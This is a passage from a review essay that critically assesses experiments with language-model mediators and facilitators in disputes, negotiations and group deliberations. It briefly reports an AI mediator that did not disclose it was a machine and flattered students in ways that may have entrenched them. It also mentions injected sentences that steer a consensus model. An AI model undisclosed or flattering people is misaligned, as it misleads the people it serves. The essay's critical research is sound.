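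All twelve models averaged between 7.81 and 8.41. Commercial models scored only slightly higher on average than open ones, although Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models clearly outperform open ones. GPT-5 averaged 8.21, the same as Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Either calming a flame war takes very little ability, or the judge's scores don't distinguish good mediation from mediocre mediation. The second explanation seems more likely, because the judge was a small model, Llama 3 8B. The marking scheme may also have favoured GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models, because models of the same name were used to help write it.

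Li and colleagues compared AI and human mediator messages only on style, and nobody rated which messages were better. They calculated eleven measures of language and found that the AI messages were much longer and harder to read, by about two standard deviations in readability. The AI messages also contained fewer questions and fewer hostile words, and addressed people as "you" less often.

It is also unclear who wrote the human messages. Li and colleagues say trained annotators acting as mediators wrote them, and cite Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) as the source. But that paper, *Multilingual Content Moderation*, describes 1.8 million ordinary Reddit comments, labeled by whether moderators kept or removed them. If the "human mediations" are ordinary comments, we can learn very little about mediators from the comparison.

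### Weak human baselines

None of the humans in these comparisons was a professional mediator. McLaughlin (2026) argued in *AI and Mediation*, a presentation to UNCITRAL in March, that every comparison in the field had used untrained volunteers or law students, so the evidence overstates how well AI performs relative to people. Bergen and Kraus (2026) have since tested a system against professionals in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, but only in private interviews that prepare one party for a negotiation.

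One earlier study, *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), used people with more legal expertise. Legal experts in China reconstructed how the mediation of 20 real civil disputes might have gone, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, generated its own versions from the same case descriptions. Panels of three legal experts then compared the two versions on 18 points. On 13 of these, they rated the versions as tied in at least 85% of the disputes. They preferred the AI mediator's preliminary solution in ten disputes and the human one in two. On awareness of fairness, they preferred the human version in five disputes and the AI version in two.

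People who have passed a law exam are a better baseline than crowd workers, but they aren't necessarily mediators. Both versions were scripts in which the author invented the parties' lines as well as the mediator's, so the author could make any intervention work by having the parties respond well to it.

McLaughlin assumes that professionals would do better than novices in such comparisons. This is plausible for actual mediation, but professionals wouldn't necessarily get better ratings for a single message. Couple therapy is a useful parallel because a therapist also has to respond to two people who are upset with each other. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave 18 short scenarios to 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, who knew they were competing with ChatGPT. The experts voted for the best human response to each scenario, and the research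 team picked ChatGPT's best. A panel of 830 people then rated the selected responses on qualities such as empathy and cultural sensitivity. On a scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the experts 26.1.

So experts can lose these comparisons too. Either ChatGPT was as good as the experts at this task, or people who read a single response can't recognise expertise. If the second explanation is right, we wouldn't learn much about who mediates better by adding professional mediators to a study of message ratings.

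### Rewarding fluent writing

ChatGPT's responses in the therapy study were about 1.9 times as long as the experts' and more positive in tone. Its instructions also defined in detail most of the qualities the panel would rate. Hatch and colleagues checked the effect of length and word choice using a second set of scores, generated by a language model. Adjusting for these differences reduced ChatGPT's lead on empathy from 0.75 standard deviations to 0.25, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, but slightly increased its lead on cultural competence. All of these estimates are rough because the study had only 36 responses.

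Ratings of ordinary chatbots show a similar pattern. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people who had first reported what they valued in an AI's answers. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities people had been asked about. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this doesn't prove that people reward length for its own sake.

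*Robots in the Middle* is less exposed to this problem, because the AI and human mediators both wrote one or two sentences for each type of intervention. But none of the human mediators was a native English speaker, and the researchers suspect that grammar mistakes and expectations about tone influenced the verdicts too much. A tenant about to lose a deposit probably cares less about the mediator's grammar than an evaluator does. Hale and colleagues don't report limiting message length, and their novices had no financial reason to polish their messages.

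Blind ratings may also overstate how well AI would do in a real mediation, where the parties should know when the mediator is a machine. In the therapy study, the panel gave an average of 29.5 to responses they attributed to a therapist and 23.8 to those they attributed to ChatGPT, a much larger gap than ChatGPT's actual lead. They made these guesses after rating the responses, so some may have guessed ChatGPT because they disliked what they had read. But McLaughlin also cites research in which AI-written messages made people feel heard, and the effect dropped significantly when they knew a machine had written them.

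### Messages that nobody answers

Raters can judge some parts of mediation quite well, such as whether a message is clear, whether it insults someone and whether it gets the facts of the dispute wrong. In *Robots in the Middle*, the humans misunderstood the disputes more often than GPT-4o did. This finding probably deserves more weight than the evaluators' overall preferences, because anyone can check it against the four messages.

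Tone is harder for an outsider to judge. The evaluators thought phrases such as "I completely understand" worked well, but they had nothing at stake, and a real party may see sympathy for the other side as bias. Researchers could easily test for this by asking half the raters to imagine being the buyer and half the seller, then checking whether both groups find the message fair.

The crowd workers who thought GPT-4's messages made a resolution more likely were predicting an effect that nobody could check, because the buyer and seller had finished arguing long before. Rating single messages also leaves out most of a mediator's work. A question about what the buyer wants most is useful mainly because of what the mediator does with the answer, and a mediator who suggests a caucus still has to run it.

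Hale and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and in the second half of their paper they put novice mediators into live chats with two disputants. When Hale and Gratch later let an AI mediate live disputes, the AI did not significantly reduce the number of impasses.

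## Live experiments with human disputants

Researchers have to put a mediator into a dispute while people are still arguing to see how they respond to its messages, and few such experiments have used language models. The two closest to a full mediation use the same invented dispute over a basketball jersey. Others test one part of a mediator's work, such as preparing someone for a negotiation or improving a deal both sides have already accepted.

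### The jersey dispute

Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) designed the dispute in *KODIS* to provoke strong emotions. A buyer orders a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew but receives a generic one. The seller insists that the listing never named a player and that all sales are final. Each side reads a different version of events and learns that the other has posted a damaging review. The pair then argue by text chat over the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and apologies. After eight messages, either can propose final terms or walk away, which counts as an impasse.

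People get angry in these disputes even though the jersey is imaginary. About 18% of the human pairs in *KODIS* ended in impasse, compared with 3.5% in a similar exercise in ordinary deal-making, even though walking away cost them most of a cash bonus. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. Sellers mostly didn't respond in kind in the disputes that settled, but in those that ended in impasse they answered anger with anger, and the buyers grew angrier still. A mediator that could interrupt this escalation might prevent some of the impasses.

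Hale and Gratch added a mediator. They recruited 164 Americans through Prolific to play the seller, while GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers don't get angry enough to need mediating. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, novices from Prolific mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The AI and the novices had nearly identical instructions and could speak after any message. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini decided when to step in and GPT-5, a larger and slower model, wrote the messages. This kept the chat fast because GPT-5 ran only when the mediator intervened.

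The sellers read in a debriefing that the buyer, and in some cases the mediator, was software. The experiment therefore probably shows how people respond to an AI they take for a person.

### How much any mediator could add

Before the chat, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues according to how much they cared about each. The GPT-4o buyer always used the average weights of the human buyers in *KODIS*. A party's score for an agreement is

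U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄

where each w is the number of points the party put on an issue, and each ℓ is how far the party got its way on that issue. It is 1 for a complete win, 0 for a complete loss and 0.5 for a partial refund. Walking away scores zero. Sellers earned a bonus of up to $3 based on their score, so they had a reason to pursue the goals they had stated.

Integrative potential, the measure of how far the parties' priorities differ, is

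IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ × ‖s‖)

Here b is the list of the buyer's points and s is the list of the seller's, with the issues in the same order. The dot product b · s is the sum, over all issues, of the buyer's points times the seller's points. The length of a list, written ‖b‖ for the buyer, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

The table gives the buyer's weights, the average weights of the sellers in the experiment, and those of an invented seller who cares mostly about the buyer's review.

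| Issue | Buyer | Average seller | Review-focused seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 10 |
| Buyer's review | 14 | 30.3 | 70 |
| Seller's review | 16 | 15.7 | 10 |
| Apology from the other side | 13 | 15.1 | 10 |
| Integrative potential with the buyer | – | 0.08 | 0.59 |

For the review-focused seller, b · s is 570 + 980 + 160 + 130 = 1,840. The two lists have lengths of about 62.2 and 72.1, and their product is about 4,486. The potential is therefore 1 − 1,840/4,486, or about 0.59. The same calculation gives only about 0.08 for the average seller, because both sides care most about the refund.

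Scoring two possible deals shows what these numbers mean for a mediator:

| Outcome | Buyer | Average seller | Review-focused seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half refund, both reviews removed, both apologise | 57.5 | 64.9 | 85 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review removed, both apologise | 70 | 61.1 | 90 |
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the average seller, every other deal on the four issues is worse for at least one side than the obvious compromise in the first row, so even a perfect mediator couldn't find one that both would prefer. With the review-focused seller, both sides do better than that compromise if the buyer gets a full refund and the seller's own review stays up, and their total rises from 142.5 to 160.

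But the first deal is worth 142.5 points more than walking away, about eight times what the better trade adds. A mediator in this dispute could therefore do far more good by keeping people from walking away than by finding better trades.

Individual sellers differed a lot in how many points they gave the refund (the standard deviation was about 20), so many pairs had more to trade than the averages suggest. The formula also leaves out the gains from exchanging apologies. A person loses no points by apologising, so both sides can get full points for receiving an apology. Two people who each put all 100 points on receiving an apology would have an integrative potential of zero, yet both could get everything they wanted.

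### Impasses

The AI-mediated disputes ended in impasse least often, and those with a novice mediator did so most often:

| Mediator | Disputes | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

If mediation had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (p = .53). Compared with no mediator, the AI might prevent as many as 25 impasses in every 100 disputes or cause as many as 11. It would take around 800 disputes in each group to tell reliably whether a seven-point gap is real. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the AI helps people settle.

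The novice mediators earned an extra $1.50 to $3 if the parties agreed, with more for agreements that realised more of the possible joint gains, and nothing extra if someone walked away. Even with this kind of incentive, which the *Model Standards* discourage, parties with a novice mediator settled no more often than parties without a mediator.

The AI buyer is a bigger problem. Without a mediator, 54% of these disputes ended in impasse, three times the rate between two people in *KODIS*. The payoff for walking away can't explain the difference, because it was 70 cents in the earlier study and nothing in this one. GPT-4o probably conceded less readily than most people would. This gave the mediators more impasses to prevent, but one side of every dispute depended on how a single language model reacts to a mediator. GPT-4o may have accepted GPT-5's tidy proposals more readily than a person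 would, or it may have repeated its demands whatever anyone said, so the mediators could help human buyers either less or more.

Hale and colleagues, whose comparison of GPT-4's and novices' messages appeared in the previous section, also ran the jersey dispute with people as buyer, seller and novice mediator. They collected 98 chats. About a fifth ended in impasse, close to the usual rate for human pairs. The mediator spoke at least once in about 83% of the chats. Disputes settled 81% of the time when the mediator spoke and 77% of the time when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .91). Mediators tend to step in when a chat is going badly, so this comparison isn't a fair test of their interventions. The mediators thought more highly of their own performance than the buyers and sellers did.

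No AI took part in these chats, but Hale and colleagues wanted to know whether novices did better when they behaved like one. They removed the mediator's messages from each transcript and had GPT-4o mark where it would have intervened. To measure the distance between the two patterns, they compared the novice's and GPT-4o's running totals of interventions after each message and added up the absolute differences. For example, if the novice intervenes once, after message 4, and GPT-4o would have intervened once, after message 6, the distance is 2.

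Novices whose timing was closer to GPT-4o's had better results. In the half of the chats where the timing was most similar, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = .08). Buyers and sellers in the more similar half also gave higher ratings on all four parts of the Subjective Value Inventory.

This could easily happen even if good timing had no effect. If GPT-4o would have stepped in more often than the novice did, the difference persists to the end of the chat, so long, heated arguments produce large distances. If neither would have stepped in, the distance is zero. A short, calm dispute that was always going to settle therefore looks as if the novice mediated it like an AI.

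The second comparison is less exposed to this problem because it uses only chats in which the novice spoke. At each point where the novice spoke, GPT-4o wrote its own message and chose a reason for it, such as escalation or a misunderstanding. Novices who more often chose the same reason as GPT-4o had significantly fewer impasses (p = .013). This is better evidence, but disputes that are easier to interpret may also be easier to settle.

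If behaving like an AI really cut impasses from 29% to 11%, replacing the novice with an AI should help a great deal. The AI did better than the novices by 11 points in Hale and Gratch's experiment, but that gap is too uncertain to settle the matter. Outperforming novices would also be a modest achievement, since neither experiment found that novices helped.

### Anger

The AI did better than the novices at calming people down. GPT-4.1 scored each message by dividing one point among six emotions and a neutral category. "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD", for example, scored 0.9 for anger. Hale and Gratch added up the scores for anger, fear and sadness in the seller's messages just before and after each time the mediator spoke. The average fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator and didn't change significantly with the novices.

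People often calm down after their angriest moment, whether or not a mediator steps in. To allow for this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have sent a message. Sellers didn't become significantly less negative after those points, which makes it more likely that the AI's messages caused the drop. Positive emotions also rose with the AI, from 0.09 to 0.14, but the evidence that this change differed between the three groups is weak (p = .11).

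The emotion scores are the weak part of the study. Hale and Gratch asked people to rate 50 of the sellers' messages and compared their ratings with GPT-4.1's. The correlation was a moderate 0.58 for anger, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The fear scores seem to have contributed about as much to the main result as the anger scores did, so part of the improvement is in a score almost unrelated to the fear that human readers saw. The AI probably did reduce the anger in sellers' messages, but it is unclear by how much. The scores also measure what sellers wrote, not what they felt, and people may write more politely in front of a mediator while staying just as angry.

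People role-playing a dispute over a jersey sale have little at stake. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a system on couples arguing about their own conflicts. The system coaches each partner privately and never speaks to both, so it isn't quite a mediator. When someone tries to send an insult, a threat or an accusation, it holds the message back and suggests a gentler version, which the writer can use, change or ignore. Either partner can also ask it what the other might be feeling. Chan and colleagues avoided a visible mediator because couples may treat it as a referee and compete to be declared right.

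In the main part of the study, 31 people each had four 16-minute arguments by text with their partner. They had no help in one argument, and in the others the system gave a bare warning, neutral suggestions or warm, encouraging ones. Afterwards, they used a seven-point scale to rate how constructively the two of them had communicated.

| Type of help | Median rating |
|---|---|
| None | 5.00 |
| Bare warning | 5.29 |
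| Neutral suggestions | 5.71 |
| Warm suggestions | 5.71 |

Both kinds of suggestion did significantly better than no help, but the warning alone did not. Giving people something better to say may therefore be more useful than making them pause. However, the participants knew which version they were using and rated themselves, and Chan and colleagues had excluded the topics that couples found most threatening.

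Seven couples, too few for a statistical comparison, then used the system for quarrels that came up over the next four weeks. Most people in the lab had thought the warm version was the most effective, but during real quarrels the neutral version was more practical because angry people had little patience for longer messages. AI mediators may have this problem too, since they tend to write at length.

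### Finding trades

Hale and Gratch also tested whether the AI helped the parties find joint gains. They compared it only with the novices, and looked at how the two sides' combined points varied with integrative potential. The AI's advantage grew by 0.37 standard deviations of joint points for each extra standard deviation of potential, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). The same effect was significant for the human seller's points (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16).

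Hale and Gratch describe this as growing the pie. But walking away counts as zero points, and more than half of the disputes in this comparison ended that way. The AI could have got the same result by settling more of the disputes with high potential, without finding better deals in any of them. Comparing only the settled disputes would help to separate the two explanations, although there were just 50. The analysis also left out the unmediated disputes, so it can't show that the AI created more value than no mediation would have.

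The evidence that the AI tried to find trades is much stronger. It suggested one at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. In one dispute, it asked whether the parties would accept either a return for a full refund, with the buyer paying the postage, or a partial refund, with the buyer keeping the jersey. A novice in another dispute told the parties that they "will have to make some compromises", without proposing any. As Hale and Gratch note, the AI's frequent suggestions of solutions make it closer to an evaluative mediator than a facilitative one, even though they prompted it to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

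Some of the AI's proposals included terms outside the four issues, such as return postage and store credit. The points can't measure what these terms are worth. For example, a seller who got the jersey back could resell it, but the score doesn't include the resale value. The experiment may therefore understate what the AI achieved in the disputes it settled.

In another way, the set-up was too easy, because the mediators could see both sides' points. This probably helped the AI more, because a model can compare two lists of numbers instantly, while a crowd worker in the middle of an argument may never look at them. Sellers' priorities also changed. When they stated them again after the chat, the correlation with their original ranking was only 0.58, so a mediator working from the original points could be pursuing something the seller no longer wanted most.

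Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, gave their AI a harder job because it had to ask people what they wanted. Their trial also had a person on each side, but they were negotiating a sale, not a dispute. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the buyer was a small-business owner who wanted it. Of the 344 participants, 319 reached an agreement and rated it.

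In half of the experiment, the deal the pair negotiated was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately after they had agreed, then proposed a revised deal. It had access to the deal and the chat, but not to each person's private instructions about their role and goals. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted it. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure, called a post-settlement settlement, in 1985.

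This timing makes it less risky to reveal secrets. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide this while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed a price, the buyer can admit the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. The seller can't use the deadline to raise the price, because the original deal stands unless both agree to change it. A party could still exaggerate its needs to get more out of the revision, but a mediator can make disclosure safer this way without any subsidy.

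Both sides accepted the AI's revision in 65 of 75 pairs. People who had the AI rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, against 4.90 for people without it, and also rated the agreement as fairer. Older software for the same purpose did far worse in a study Yang and Nyarko cite, where only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement improved their deal. That software required people to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas the AI drafted a revision and asked each side to accept or reject it.

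The AI made modest changes to the agreements. It left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly filled in practical details, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Such details can prevent a later dispute, but they are easy to accept. The participants also had a reason to accept a longer contract, because they knew their bonus depended on the other terms as well as the price. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that part of the rise in satisfaction may come from the attention participants received in the interview or from receiving an offer presented as good for both sides. A fairer comparison would have interviewed everyone and given only some of them a useful proposal.

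Neither trial provides much evidence about who gains when one side is weaker. *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial, planned to run until March 2027, that is motivated by evidence that informal mediation can disadvantage less powerful parties. However, its mediator follows fixed rules, so the results may not apply to a language model, whose responses are open-ended.

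### Preparing each side in private

Bergen and Kraus studied an earlier stage, the private talk between a mediator and one party before the joint session. Mediators often skip this talk. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive preparation in civil cases and 61% in family cases. For many people, the alternative to an AI at this stage is therefore no preparation.

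In the first study, 38 students each spent eight to ten minutes preparing for a negotiation with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with an AI and 18 with professional mediators, the only comparison between an AI and professionals in these experiments. The AI was a chain of four GPT-4o programs. One estimated what the student wanted, another wrote the messages, a third checked each message before the student saw it, and the last wrote a report for a human mediator to use in the joint session. The AI introduced itself as a mediator without saying it was a machine, though it was instructed to say so if asked.

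The AI was better than the professionals at working out what the students wanted. Its root-mean-square error, an average that gives more weight to large mistakes, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals. This is the most impressive result in the study, because inferring people's priorities is central to a mediator's work and the accuracy of the estimates doesn't depend on anyone's taste in writing. But it comes from one simple scenario with three known issues. The AI also had a separate program just for estimating, while the professionals presumably had to form their impressions while running the conversation.

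Bergen and Kraus call the AI "broadly comparable" to the professionals in the students' own ratings. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Both groups of students also became more confident of a good outcome for everyone. Neither group became significantly more prepared to understand the other side, which is one of the main purposes of the exercise.

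These ratings are weak evidence that the two are equally good. Bergen and Kraus tested whether each group improved, but not whether the groups differed, and they had no group that prepared alone. Ten minutes of thinking about the roommates might have raised everyone's confidence without any mediator. The averages also don't fit the stated number of students, because 20 people answering in whole numbers can't average 3.47, though 15 can. The professionals' averages fit a group of 11 instead of 18, so the table probably leaves out about a third of the participants.

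The clearest difference was in how often the mediators told students that they were right or doing well. The AI did this in 36.6% of its messages and the professionals in 18.9%, and students often commented that the AI was too positive. Students also rated each issue's importance to them from one to five before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the professionals.

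Bergen and Kraus interpret this as the AI making people more entrenched. That would be a serious fault in a mediator, because someone who thinks every issue is vital has nothing to trade. It would also fit chatbots' tendency to flatter people in other settings. But with so few students, the finding is only suggestive. Someone might also rate an issue as more important because the conversation helped them understand why they cared about it, which is a legitimate result of good preparation.

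For the second study, Bergen and Kraus rewrote the prompts. The AI now had to challenge vague answers, ask what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently, and make students consider how likely their plans were to work. The checking program also became stricter and flagged 22.2% of messages, up from 2.6%. Among 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the professionals' level.

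So it was easy to make the AI less flattering, at least by this count. The checking program had failed in the first study because each compliment was acceptable on its own. The problem was the number of compliments, which a program that approves messages one at a time can miss. The change may have weakened the AI's effect on students' trust in it, which still rose by 0.41 points but no longer significantly. However, Bergen and Kraus didn't assign students randomly between the old and new versions, so this difference could be chance.

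Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the new prompts stopped students from becoming firmer about their issues, and none of the students went on to negotiate. Both gaps matter because the system is designed to prepare every party to a dispute at the same time. If a private talk with an AI makes each person slightly more attached to their demands, the two sides could begin the joint session further apart than they would have without preparation.

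## Experiments with groups seeking a common position

When five strangers discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16, the mediator's job is to write a statement they can all endorse. Unlike a landlord and tenant in a dispute, the strangers don't want anything from each other or owe each other anything. They give up nothing by endorsing the statement, and they have no minimum terms to hide. This is easier in most respects than mediating a dispute, but the best-known claim that AI mediates better than people comes from an experiment of this kind.

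### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, recruited 5,734 adults in the UK to train and test it. Groups of about five people spend roughly 15 minutes on each question and never talk to one another:

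1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, much smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several winners, which the group then ranks.
5. Each person writes a critique of the statement that came top.
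6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

The smaller model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives each draft a score r for each person, and the scores are related to preferences by the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If draft A scores one point more than draft B, for example, the person has about a 73% chance of preferring A.

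The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose the drafts on the voting age are to lower it, to lower it only for local elections, and to keep it at 18:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it | Local elections only | Keep it |
| One | Local elections only | Lower it | Keep it |
| Two | Keep it | Local elections only | Lower it |

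The local-elections draft wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, even though only one person likes it best. But if that person switched their first and second choices, "lower it" would beat both alternatives by three to two, and two people would get the statement they like least. The rule produces a compromise here only because no draft is the first choice of a majority.

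The designers could instead have added up how much each person likes a draft, or looked only at the least satisfied person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that both methods require comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and that people could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid both problems, but they give a mild objection the same weight as a strong one. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

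### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators were novices who received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus each time the group preferred theirs, which could raise their pay by about half. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

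This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Members of the public with brief training still won 44% of the time, so professional mediators might well have won more often than the machine. The machine also chose among many drafts, but the comparison left out the critiques, which improved its statements in other experiments. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale than on "superhuman" mediation, because the machine took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

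The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people outside the groups rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, which matter more in a mediator than clear prose.

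MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* describes a letter in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that people may have rated the system highly because they thought it was objective. This is probably less of a problem for the 56% figure than for the other results. According to the news report *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations*, Google DeepMind did not explicitly tell participants in this comparison that an AI would write statements, although the consent form mentioned algorithms.

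The result is also old by the standards of the field, since both parts of the machine were versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Newer models write much better, but when Tessler and colleagues simply prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, to do the same job, it seemed to do worse than the specially trained Chinchilla. A general chatbot may therefore need more than good writing to match the system.

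### Changes of opinion

Before and after the deliberation, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side. A group split four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such move in every five discussions. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

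People's opinions might have converged simply because they learned what the others thought. To check, the researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change. This is good evidence that the statements had an effect beyond that of reading opinions. It doesn't show that the machine works better than conversation, because nobody in either condition talked to the rest of the group. Opinions also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement.

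Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Agreement within groups rose again. Across all the groups, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75% and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

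When separate groups all move in the same direction, the AI may be pushing them. The researchers tested whether groups moved more when the AI's statements leaned further in that direction, and found no significant link. A test of this size could still have missed a modest bias.

### Minority views

A system that maximises endorsement could just write what the majority thinks. To test whether the Habermas Machine did this, Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers and measured where it fell on a line from "I disagree" to "I agree". They then estimated the weight of minority opinions in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because the minority had more to object to.

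So the critiques gave dissenters some influence. But the measure only captures how far a statement leans towards each side, and a statement could lean the right amount while leaving out the argument the minority cared about most. Overall, people's own opinions still shifted towards the majority.

Tessler and colleagues think the method could extend to hundreds of people, but they tested it on groups of about five. It may represent minority views less well in larger groups. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had several language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on tariffs and on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that such summaries can depend on the order in which the model receives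 the opinions. The Habermas Machine might do better because it uses predicted votes and critiques, which these summaries did not.

Tessler and colleagues also assume that people take part in good faith. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists sentences that a participant could add to an opinion to make the model adopt it as the consensus.

### Helping a live discussion

With the Habermas Machine, everyone takes turns on a schedule, so the system needs no rule for when to speak. Other researchers have put LLMs into live group chats as facilitators. The groups work on tasks called hidden profiles, in which each member knows different facts and the group can find the best option only by combining them.

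Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. With one point added for each good fact and one subtracted for each bad fact, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and its closest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But the facts each person received gave Myloria 3 points and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so everyone started out preferring Myloria.

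Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained person or GPT-4o, who had no facts about the cities.

| Help | Every member contributed a new fact | Facts shared favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
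| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

With GPT-4o's help, groups brought up 2.9 more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. But they didn't make better decisions, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Many groups chose Myloria even though the facts already on the screen pointed to Eldoron. A mediator could have the same trouble with disputants who have made up their minds.

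Participants thought GPT-4o was better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. It posted every 90 seconds, and its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups made better decisions with AI help. Each of the 138 groups had three members, who had to pick the best of three job candidates. After each message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It intervened only if one of these scored above 70. GPT-5 was not given the correct answer. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with AI help, compared with 32.6% of those without.

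This is a large improvement, but part of it may come from more agreement rather than better thinking. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously. A facilitator could therefore raise the success rate by persuading one holdout to join two people who were already right.

Any of several differences could explain why the two experiments had different results. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, which intervened only when that seemed useful and argued against early agreement. They also paid a bonus for the right answer, which Alsobay and colleagues did not, and their participants didn't all start out preferring the same wrong option. Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators, so their result can't show that the AI is better than a person.

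The study also compared two ways of delivering the AI's messages. In half of the groups with AI help, everyone saw the same messages, and in the other half the AI wrote to each person privately. Each version led to 26 correct decisions out of 46, but people liked the shared messages more, and some disliked that the AI told each member something different. Disputants have more reason to be suspicious, so it may be harder for an AI mediator that relies on private caucuses to earn their trust.

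Everyone in these tasks wants the same outcome and has no reason to hide facts, so the results are more relevant to disputes caused by a misunderstanding than to disputes where someone is bluffing.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, on opposite sides of a war, could support together. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, between April and July 2024. More than 100 people took part, in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

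Each group first held a dialogue of its own, and about 120 people then joined a common one. They answered questions anonymously online and voted on each other's answers. Software estimated the votes people hadn't cast and looked for answers with support on every side, mainly by ranking each answer s by its support in the group that liked it least:

a_min(s) = min(a₁, a₂, a₃)

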